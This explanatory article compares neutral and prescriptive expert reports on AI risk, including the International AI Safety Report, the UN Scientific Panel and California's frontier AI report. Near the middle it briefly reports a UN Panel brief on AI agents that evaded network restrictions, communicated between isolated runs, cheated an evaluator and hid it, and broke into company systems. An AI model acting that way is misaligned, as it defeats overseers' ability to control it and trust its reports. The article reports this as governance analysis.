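# Policy-neutral and prescriptive expert reports on AI risk

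## What separates a neutral report from a prescriptive one

Governments often ask outside experts for a report before deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence. In a policy-neutral report, the experts describe the evidence, and sometimes the available measures, without saying which measures a government should adopt. In a prescriptive report, they recommend broad principles or specific measures to policymakers. Many of these reports concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which laws often define by the computation used to train them.

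The main neutral example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel endorses no policy, and the writers, who had full discretion over the content, state that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The UK government described the first edition, published in January 2025, in nearly the same words.

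In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly set a similar rule for a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 40 experts). It asked the Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, meaning one that informs decisions without recommending any. The formula comes from climate assessment. The Panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, made no recommendations. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, co-chairs Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa wanted the Panel to keep strictly to the evidence and feared that recommendations would politicise its work.

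*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the main prescriptive case. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very expensive AI models to test them and limit the risks they found. He seems to have wanted both neutral analysis and policy recommendations. Axios, in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), quoted his call for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models", while Fortune (2024) described a task force that would come up with guardrails for future legislation. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a vocal opponent of SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The report contains eight principles for officials to consider when they write new laws. It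 also states that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation".

Some experts work on both kinds of report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's lead writers, also belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups start from the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly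 says that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

The International AI Safety Report responds to the dilemma by summarising what researchers know, identifying gaps in the evidence and leaving governments to decide when to act. Bommasani and colleagues quote the dilemma at length but go further, arguing that if missing evidence is the obstacle, governments can adopt rules that produce it, such as rules on public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

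That step requires not just facts but a judgement that better evidence is worth the burden on developers, which the California group made. It also only partly resolves the dilemma, because an incident register mostly records harm that has already happened, and would come too late if the first serious incident were irreversible.

### Five levels of prescription

Experts can decline to recommend anything, hand a legislature a finished bill, or take one of several positions in between. These positions differ in how much of the decision the experts leave to someone else. The table illustrates this with fictional sentences about incident reporting, which means that AI developers tell a public authority when their systems cause or nearly cause serious harm.

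| Level | What experts might write about incident reporting |
|---|---|
| Findings only | "Developers usually learn of serious incidents before regulators do, and no public body holds a complete record." |
| Options with consequences | "Voluntary reporting would cost developers little but would probably miss embarrassing cases, while mandatory reporting would catch more of them and require a staffed agency to read the reports." |
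| General principles | "Governments should be able to learn promptly about serious AI incidents." |
| Specific measures | "The legislature should require frontier developers to report any incident that causes death or serious injury to the state emergency office within ten days." |
| Draft legal text | "A frontier developer shall notify the Office of a reportable incident no later than ten days after discovery, and a developer that fails to do so is liable for a civil penalty of up to $500,000." |

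The reports are ordered by how far the experts narrow the choice of policy, not by how much they write about policy. An options report lists alternative policies and the likely consequences of each without choosing among them. It may describe reporting schemes in far more detail than a page of principles does and still leave the whole choice open.

The International AI Safety Report mainly presents findings and only partly covers options. Most of it covers what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but the chapter on risk management also catalogues measures. Incident reporting appears there in an alphabetical table of governance practices, with a definition and a mention of existing platforms. Bengio and colleagues come closest to endorsing the idea when they write that "researchers and policymakers have discussed" more systematic reporting as a possible way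 to set priorities, promote trust and improve developers' incentives, which attributes the idea to others. They are equally reserved about SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers at frontier developers, describing what it requires and noting that it is too early to assess the effects. They do not compare the likely results of voluntary reporting, mandatory reporting and no reporting, as a full options report would.

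The California Report states general principles and is less prescriptive than its reputation suggests. Its principle on incidents, for which it uses the medical term "adverse event reporting", is that reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI". Read literally, that is a finding rather than a recommendation. In the detailed discussion, however, Bommasani and colleagues favour a hybrid system with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would begin with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports do not obscure important ones, and they recommend that the responsible agencies review submissions often and revise the list.

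The California Report on Frontier AI Policy both lists options and gives advice on thresholds, the cut-offs that decide which companies a rule covers. It describes four bases for a threshold (the developer's size, the cost of the model, its measured capabilities and its impact in use) with examples from other industries, as an options report would. Within a few pages, it also advises against generic thresholds based on company size and against using training computation alone, which is close to recommending a specific measure. Its proposal for incident reporting is less specific and names no agency to run the system, no deadline, no penalty and no exact definition of a reportable event. Some people who commented on the March 2025 draft objected to this lack of detail and asked for precise definitions of "incident" and "harm" and a detailed reporting process.

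Other bodies have been more willing to recommend specific measures. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, recommended incident reporting within 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting under one of ten "gaps" and closed with formal conclusions and recommendations. The committee's members are politicians, though, and are not expected to stay neutral on what the law should be.

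### Pielke's four roles for experts

The levels describe documents, but the most useful vocabulary for describing the experts themselves comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*. He argued that scientists choose whether and how to engage in politics, and that this choice affects both science and policy. Pielke later restated his four roles for experts in an online series of the same name.

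The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that such a person exists. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's questions when science can answer them, as expert advisory committees commonly do. The issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choice, often to a single outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or expand that range. Pielke compares this last role to a travel website, which shows people "what we could do, not what we should do".

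Honest brokering takes much more work than keeping quiet about policy, though the two are easily confused. On incident reporting, a broker would have to study how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity handle it, work out which arrangements might suit AI, perhaps devise a new one, and set out what each would cost and what it would miss. The decision-maker then narrows the choice "based on his or her own preferences and values", as Pielke's book puts it in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis's *Devaluing Science*. A panel that merely declines to recommend leaves the decision-maker with whatever options lobbyists and officials have already brought. That is sometimes enough, and Pielke concedes that a broker may be unnecessary where advocacy groups together cover all the choices. Where a broker is needed, he thinks a committee will do better than an individual, because hardly anyone knows everything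 relevant to a policy question or sees past their own biases.

On these definitions, the International AI Safety Report is mainly science arbitration, with some brokering where it catalogues measures. The California report is harder to place. It does a fair amount of brokering, and its models include reporting schemes from aviation safety and vaccine monitoring. But it also advises against certain thresholds, which narrows the range of choice, so it is partly issue advocacy, of a mild and open kind. Pielke regards advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who promotes a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter.

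A panel with a neutral mandate can still face that complaint. Pielke made it against the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. A more basic objection to his scheme is Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency, which is taken up in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science. The essay's alternative is the "thoughtful partisan", who recognises this and still tries to help people solve the problem together.

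The same person can also chair a neutral report and argue for a policy in the same week. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio argued that an international agreement on AI is in the rational interest of various countries. The article notes that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair, but readers may not make that distinction.

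### What trust and influence can mean

Neutral and prescriptive reports can be compared by how many people and governments trust them and by how much they change the law. The UN Panel's co-chairs were thinking of trust when they left out recommendations for fear of politicisation. A report could be widely trusted without leading to any change in the law.

Trust can mean acceptance by the public, governments, companies or legislators, and each shows in different ways. Surveys and experiments can measure whether the public believes a report or its authors. Governments show acceptance when they nominate experts or present the findings as sound. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does both on its web page *International AI safety report 2026*, which names Australia's representative on the advisory panel and repeats that the report makes no specific recommendations. Companies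 can take part in the review, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did for the 2026 edition, although reviewing a draft takes little effort and offers a chance to change it. Legislators show acceptance when they rely on a report when drafting or debating laws.

One party's acceptance of an expert group is poor evidence that others will accept it. Axios reported that on the day of the SB 1047 veto, before the experts had written anything, Google said it looked forward to working with the governor's AI initiative. Google may have been expressing confidence in Li and her colleagues, or relief that the bill was dead. Either way, its statement doesn't indicate whether the bill's supporters would trust a group headed by one of the bill's leading critics.

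A report can influence law directly, when legislators carry a measure, a definition or an argument from it into a statute, or indirectly, through other documents. The two main cases already show an indirect link. Bommasani and colleagues "build directly upon" the first International AI Safety Report for their account of capabilities and risks, and they use its evidence dilemma to motivate their case for incident reporting. A neutral report may therefore influence a statute through a prescriptive report that draws on it.

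A strict test of a report's influence on a law is whether the law would have read differently without it. The evidence has to come from drafts, hearings and the order of events. Counting every citation can overstate influence, because a legislator can quote a report in support of a decision already made. Counting only direct influence credits only the prescriptive report and ignores the neutral report it builds on.

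## How neutral reports on AI are commissioned and written

Governments commissioned both of the main neutral reports on AI, then gave experts control of the text. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit and depends heavily on one host government. The General Assembly created the UN Panel by resolution, and the panel's members write the reports themselves.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

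In November 2023, the countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, and the UK government asked Bengio to chair it. The writers are independent of governments, but they schedule their reports to come out shortly before AI summits. They have published three so far: an interim report in May 2024 before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second edition in February 2026 before the India AI Impact Summit.

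A yearly report on AI soon goes out of date, so the team also published two shorter "Key Updates" in late 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. The full 2026 edition took about a year, starting with planning in February 2025, and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

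The second edition covers less than the first, which also dealt with bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's broader one. They also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. None of this recommends a policy, though the choice of scope affects which problems ministers will read about.

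The series seems likely to continue. At a session on the new edition on 20 February 2026, Bengio pledged to keep supporting such reporting, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Singaporean minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, were also on the panel.

### Who controls the text

Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The often-quoted figure of over 100 experts includes the advisers, although the introduction places all the experts in the writing team. The writers, led by Bengio, jointly exercised full discretion over the content.

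Governments comment mainly through the advisory panel. Countries including China, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and the United Kingdom nominated members, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, which declined to back the 2026 edition, is not listed. Panel members gave "technical feedback only", so they could point out a wrong figure or a missing study but could not remove a finding that was awkward for their own government. Governments have more power over the climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line.

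The UK government has a larger role than the others. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for its AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, Bengio's own institute. The Crown owns the copyright, though a permissive licence lets anyone reuse the text. The writers' formal discretion is therefore more important than it would be if a university had hosted the project, though this doesn't mean that British officials shaped the findings.

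Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report, but according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any writer, adviser or supporting government. This is a reasonable arrangement for a synthesis, because Bengio is responsible for whether the report describes the research fairly, and his own opinions can be more worried or more hopeful than the text.

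Some of the document's most prescriptive sentences are in a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who was not one of the report's writers. He says that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation" and calls responsible openness of models, fair access to computing power and international cooperation essential. A politician is free to write that, but a reader who skims the first pages could easily mistake it for a finding.

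### Who reviews the drafts

Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections. The writers then combined the sections into a single draft and sent it to the advisory panel, companies, civil society organisations and 24 senior advisers. The senior advisers disagree about a great deal. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues for treating AI as a normal technology. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate", so reviewers could not require changes.

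Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including most of the leading Western developers. Several had a direct interest in its contents. For example, the report has a section on the risks of models that anyone can download, and its reviewers included Meta, which releases such models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them on its website. It is hard to avoid using reviewers with an interest in the report, because the companies know things about their systems that nobody else does.

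About 30 organisations reviewed the draft as civil society, a category that Bengio and colleagues use quite broadly. It includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. It also includes SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, all of which employ people who helped to write the report. Those writers' colleagues may still have been tough reviewers, but there are few experts on AI risk, and a long list of reviewers can make the scrutiny look more independent than it was. Some of these experts also work on prescriptive reports. Cuéllar, one of the leaders of the California group, is on the list of informal reviewers.

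### How the 2026 edition writes about measures

Writers can fairly easily describe what AI systems can do without recommending anything, but avoiding recommendations is much harder in a chapter on risk management, where the subject is what companies and governments might do. Bengio and colleagues handle this partly through layout. Their report uses the heading "Challenges for policymakers" where a prescriptive report would use one such as "Recommendations", and the text below it lists decisions that others have to make.

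Incident reporting comes up under that heading in the section on risk management practices. The paragraph opens with three tasks for policymakers: deciding which risks come first, working out who is best placed to reduce them, and understanding what motivates those people. It then reports that policymakers have little information about how developers test and monitor their systems. It mentions systematic incident reporting only after this, among measures that people "have discussed" as "possible ways" to help.

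The statement that people have discussed a measure would be true even if most of them had rejected it, and with the word "possible", the writers avoid claiming that the measure would succeed. The individual words are neutral, but the paragraph as a whole comes close to advice, because it presents the measure right after saying that governments lack information and mentions no drawbacks or opposition. The executive summary is blunter. It lists incident reporting among the practices that developers can use "to gather more evidence", without expressing any doubt that it would.

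The section on open-weight models is harder to write neutrally because the policy dispute is sharper. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. This helps researchers and poorer countries, which could not afford to train such a model themselves, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

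Bengio and colleagues use the word "should" here as part of a question. They write that the properties of open-weight models have raised the question of whether some of these models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or receive special exemptions, for example from reporting rules. They endorse neither. They describe "one approach" to deciding, which is to ask how much risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, but they also raise the objection that many small increases can add up to a large one.

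They come closest to advice when they write that, if a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness "may outweigh the additional risk", though this depends on the "risk tolerance" of whoever decides. By adding that condition, they leave the value judgement to the government. Without the hedges, however, this statement amounts to a policy of letting developers release weak models freely and being more careful with strong ones. A legislator who wanted to regulate by capability could fairly quote it in support.

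The same methods recur elsewhere in the chapter. The table sets three phrases from it beside fictional sentences that make the recommendation openly.

| What Bengio and colleagues write | What a prescriptive report might say |
|---|---|
| Better data on how people use models "is relevant to such assessments" | "Developers should give researchers data on how people use their models." |
| Closing gaps in the security of model weights "would require substantial investments" | "Companies and governments should spend more on protecting model weights." |
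| Policymakers face the challenge of "deciding whether and how they should support" technical safeguards | "Governments should fund research on technical safeguards." |

The writers do openly make one kind of recommendation, repeatedly saying in their own voice that "more research is needed". Scientists rarely count this as policy advice, but governments often have to pay for the research.

### How the UN set up its Panel

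The UN Panel exists partly because of a prescriptive report. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary body to give policy advice on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, UN members took up these ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, and created both by consensus in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

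Countries wanted different things from the new bodies. In the United Nations' official account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence, while Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, stressed sovereignty, help with building capacity and a real part in the process. The resolution limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so the Panel does not assess autonomous weapons.

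An open call for Panel members in September and October 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Guterres then proposed 40 people. He weighed expertise, discipline, region and gender, and gave "due consideration" to nominations by governments. No nationality could have more than two members. The General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms in February 2026, over US objections. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and they promise not to take instructions from any government.

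The International AI Safety Report has a chair who leads a team of writers, and government nominees comment on the draft. The UN Panel's report is written by the Panel's 40 members, whom governments appointed. Governments had more influence over who wrote the UN report, but neither they nor the UN has a formal role in reviewing it. A secretariat under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, supports the Panel. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind.

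The two projects also share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the UN Panel. The Panel cites that report for the evidence dilemma and for its view that current governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient. The two reports are therefore not entirely independent sources when they agree.

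### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to deliver a report before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The members met in person for three days and held over 60 meetings online. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa told reporters that the members had written the text in about a month and a half, using data up to May. The report covers many more topics than the International AI Safety Report, with chapters on farming, schools, children, languages and elections, but in far less depth. It has 386 references, while the International AI Safety Report has more than 1,300. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented it as initial work, with a first comprehensive report to follow in 2027.

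The members worked by "broad consensus" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which means that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described the outcome slightly differently, as the minimum on which they all agreed, and argued that this made its warnings more alarming. In her account, forty people from different backgrounds move towards the centre rather than towards the most frightening claim. That is plausible, but a group can also reach agreement by including every member's favourite topic, and the report's breadth suggests that some of this happened.

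The haste shows in the wording. The Panel often states directly what something "requires", where Bengio and colleagues would report that researchers have discussed an idea. For instance, it writes that making AI more inclusive "requires systemic changes" and that a balanced approach to governance "would draw on" both binding law and voluntary codes. It also calls regular talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical", finds the existing summits and standards bodies too piecemeal, and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option" to host the talks. The word "option" keeps the sentence within the mandate. But the Panel describes no other new venue in the same detail, and as a UN body it is not the most detached judge of a UN platform.

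The Panel also treats open models more loosely. It calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology and devotes a long paragraph to its spread around the world, from Mistral in France to models from Russia, India and Japan. It then covers the dangers and notes that researchers "consistently advocate" testing before publication. Bengio and colleagues also attribute advice to other people, but "consistently advocate" is much stronger than "have discussed" because it implies that most experts favor such testing.

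### The co-chairs' reasons for neutrality

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked Bengio and Ressa for recommendations, but the co-chairs declined each time. They gave two different reasons, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

Bengio feared that politicisation would damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, by which he meant people's values and wishes. Ressa, thinking more about readers, acknowledged that declining to make recommendations might sound like a cop-out, but said that neutrality by design made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike.

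Both reasons are predictions, and Bengio's example only partly supports his. He pointed to the political wrangling over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, and said people who had seen it had advised the new Panel to separate science from policy. But the climate panel doesn't make recommendations either. Governments fight even over purely factual sentences in its summaries, because they have to approve them. The example is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, as the UN has done, but a weaker reason to leave out advice.

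Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. In June, the US government had made Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had let it restore them only the night before the launch. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, but that its members knew about the problem and that it had influenced what they chose to investigate. Ressa added that the report gave the facts in a box on Mythos and that governments would prescribe policy in Geneva.

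The report does contain most of the premises of an argument for such a body. The Panel found that most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves, that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic", and that developers restrict their models according to thresholds they define internally. But the report does not conclude that the body should be created. A government that already favours international testing can easily draw that conclusion, while one that opposes it can accept every finding and propose something else, such as stronger national institutes. This is roughly what the co-chairs wanted, though it also means that the report puts little pressure on a government that would rather do nothing.

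A reporter from the news agency AFP made a similar objection. She said the UN's climate panel had also concentrated on describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, and it had not worked. She said many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do, and asked whether being unable to do the same limited the UN Panel. Bengio answered that scientists can campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do, and that the UN had given the political work to another body.

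The co-chairs found it difficult to keep to their own rule. Asked about urgency, Ressa listed independent third-party assessment, national safety institutes and incident reporting, presenting them as things the report describes. When a journalist from Rappler, the news site Ressa co-founded, asked what would improve the evidence, Bengio remarked that this was a request for a recommendation. He then said the report pointed to a need for more investment in research outside the companies. Ressa added three measures that would help, including access for independent evaluators and common standards for reporting AI's energy and water use. The Panel can defend these as the requests for better evidence that they are. But they would still impose duties on companies, and the California group presented very similar ideas as policy principles.

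Guterres, who opened the event, was under no such rule and told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He then left before the co-chairs spoke, saying he was doing so out of respect for the Panel's independence.

### The Global Dialogue and the September brief

The co-chairs referred reporters to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. The Panel presents its evidence there, and governments, along with companies, academics and civil society, discuss what to do about it. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

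The Dialogue allows countries to share practices and look for common ground, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body". Ressa's remark that the prescribing would happen in Geneva was therefore overstated. Because the Panel cannot recommend rules and the Dialogue cannot make them, any law has to come from a national government or a body such as the EU, and the resolution obliges none of them to respond.

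The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and it issued the first on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were gathering in New York. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concerned an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with little human help, got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests. They communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. According to the brief's summary, the Panel relied on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research.

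The brief shows how much a neutral finding can depend on a definition. In February, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and concluded that current systems were not capable of this. In the brief, the Panel defined it as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition is much easier to meet, and present-day events can come close to meeting it. The agents had also become more capable in the meantime, so the change of tone between the two documents has at least two causes. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones.

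Its choice of subject also drew criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem.

On policy, the brief follows the mandate and reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, as possible options for decision-makers. The publicity followed the mandate less closely. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu: "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Lu named no law or agency, but "we need to" is the language of a recommendation. The UN's own news service went further in a story that appeared on other sites as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards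 as AI agents advance* (2026). The story reported that the Panel had called for a change in safeguards, on the same day that the Panel published a brief without recommendations.

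## Whether a report on AI risk can avoid taking sides

Bengio's case for leaving out recommendations depends on separating truth from preferences. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can do this. The disputed ideal, called value-free science, is that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a finding. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013) defends it on democratic grounds in *In defence of the value free ideal*, arguing that legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Critics reply that experts make value judgements even when they recommend nothing.

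### Choosing the topics and the measures

Writers make some of these judgements before they weigh any evidence, as Bengio and colleagues did when they narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks. The Bletchley Declaration, the summit statement behind the series, would have supported a wider scope, since Bengio and colleagues note that it mentions fairness and privacy as well as the dangers of frontier AI. They had sensible reasons for narrowing the scope, but they left out bias and privacy violations, which were among the best-documented harms in the first edition. A minister who reads only the second edition will learn much less about these two harms, which people already suffer, than about dangers that may arise.

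Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought that examples of values influencing the choice of question proved little. A defender of value-free science can reply that this choice comes before the science and that the answer may still be free of values. That reply is fair as philosophy, but the choice still matters in politics because ministers have limited time and tend to work on the problems in front of them.

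Choosing which measures to describe can have a similar effect. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* recounts how the fifth assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, included scenarios that relied heavily on a technology called BECCS. The technology, which involves burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, was largely unproven. The panel never told governments to adopt it, but since 2015 governments and other powerful bodies have increasingly treated it as a serious option. Some critics complain that the panel set out to describe the possible options and ended up narrowing them.

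The risk management chapter of the 2026 AI report has five sections, on challenges, current practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models and societal resilience. None is mainly about slowing or stopping AI development. This follows naturally from summarising research on how to manage risks, and researchers can say more about measures that companies already use than about measures nobody has tried. Still, a reader could easily conclude that the only open question is how to manage more capable systems, not whether to build them.

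### How much evidence is enough

Rudner's own argument is about the science itself. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we could accept more doubt about whether a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence.

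Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and other work. Her main example, as Betz retells it, is dioxins, which are industrial pollutants. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, regulators will shut down useful businesses, and if scientists wrongly clear dioxins, the public will remain exposed. Rudner held that scientists cannot avoid weighing such consequences. Douglas adds that ignoring them would be morally irresponsible, because policymakers act on what scientists tell them.

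An example with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. Suppose a panel must write either that a new model gives amateurs substantial help in making a biological weapon or that it does not. Based on the evidence, there is a 20% probability that it does. A false alarm would lead to needless restrictions, and a missed danger could lead to an attack. The table compares a cautious panel, which considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, with a relaxed panel, which considers them equally bad.

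| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious panel | 10 | 90 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 90 = 18 |
| Relaxed panel | 10 | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Only the cautious panel should issue the warning, although both panels agree about all the evidence. Warning has a lower expected loss than not warning when the probability of danger is above F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a missed danger. That threshold is 10% for the cautious panel and 50% for the relaxed one.

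Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had no proof that the models would do this, and a panel that required such proof might have found nothing to report in the same tests.

Bengio himself made a judgement of this kind at the UN Panel's launch in July. When a reporter asked why the IMF and the World Bank seemed unconcerned about the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, he said that economists traditionally wait for strong evidence. According to the United Nations transcript, he thought this approach had given those institutions a good reputation but might not suit the speed of AI. He may well be right, but his argument is about the harm of being late, and he made it soon after saying that truth and preferences should not mix.

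### Stating the uncertainty instead

In the example, the panel could only warn or reassure. Betz denies that scientists are ever so restricted. They can write that the probability is 20% and let each government weigh the consequences for itself. If they cannot agree on a figure, they can give a range, report the results of several models, or say only that something is possible. They can also state a conditional finding, such as what follows if one accepts a certain rate of error. Betz takes the IPCC's guidance to its authors as a model. On his reading, it tells authors who cannot agree on a probability to give a range of values, and those who cannot agree on a range to give an order of magnitude.

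Rudner had already considered whether scientists could just report the probability. He answered that a scientist who reports 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Douglas makes a similar point about uncertainty over how uncertain a claim is. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and that any remaining doubt is like doubting that the external world exists.

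Betz seems right that scientists can always retreat to a safe claim, but that claim may not be useful. Suppose the experts' estimates for the biological weapon run from 5% to 35%. A relaxed government, with a threshold of 50% for acting, can use that range because all of it lies below the threshold. A cautious government, with a threshold of 10%, can't tell from the range whether to act. It will ask which end is more likely, and the panel will again have to decide how much evidence is enough. The panel also has to decide whether to include a lone expert who says 60%, which would leave the relaxed government without an answer too.

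*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a philosophical chapter on this dispute, holds that Betz's kind of solution can work if the scientists' methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. On this view, climate science does not provide suitable conditions.

The risks of general-purpose AI are probably harder to quantify than those of a nuclear reactor. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for attaching probabilities to scenarios. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but general-purpose AI operates in settings too open-ended for such a list. Writers on AI therefore rely on words such as "plausible" and "could". Bengio and colleagues, for example, write that progress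 up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Few readers would disagree, but a finance ministry could do little with so broad a statement. The forecasts and scenarios they added to the 2026 edition of their report partly remedy this.

Hedging can also be a way to avoid responsibility. *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (Frisch, 2020) argues that it can break a "no-passing-the-buck" principle, under which scientists sometimes owe others their judgement. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* goes further, concluding that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Betz himself takes seriously the worry that officials will ignore very nuanced advice, though he notes that those who raise it offer little detailed evidence.

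### Relevant, neutral and never prescriptive

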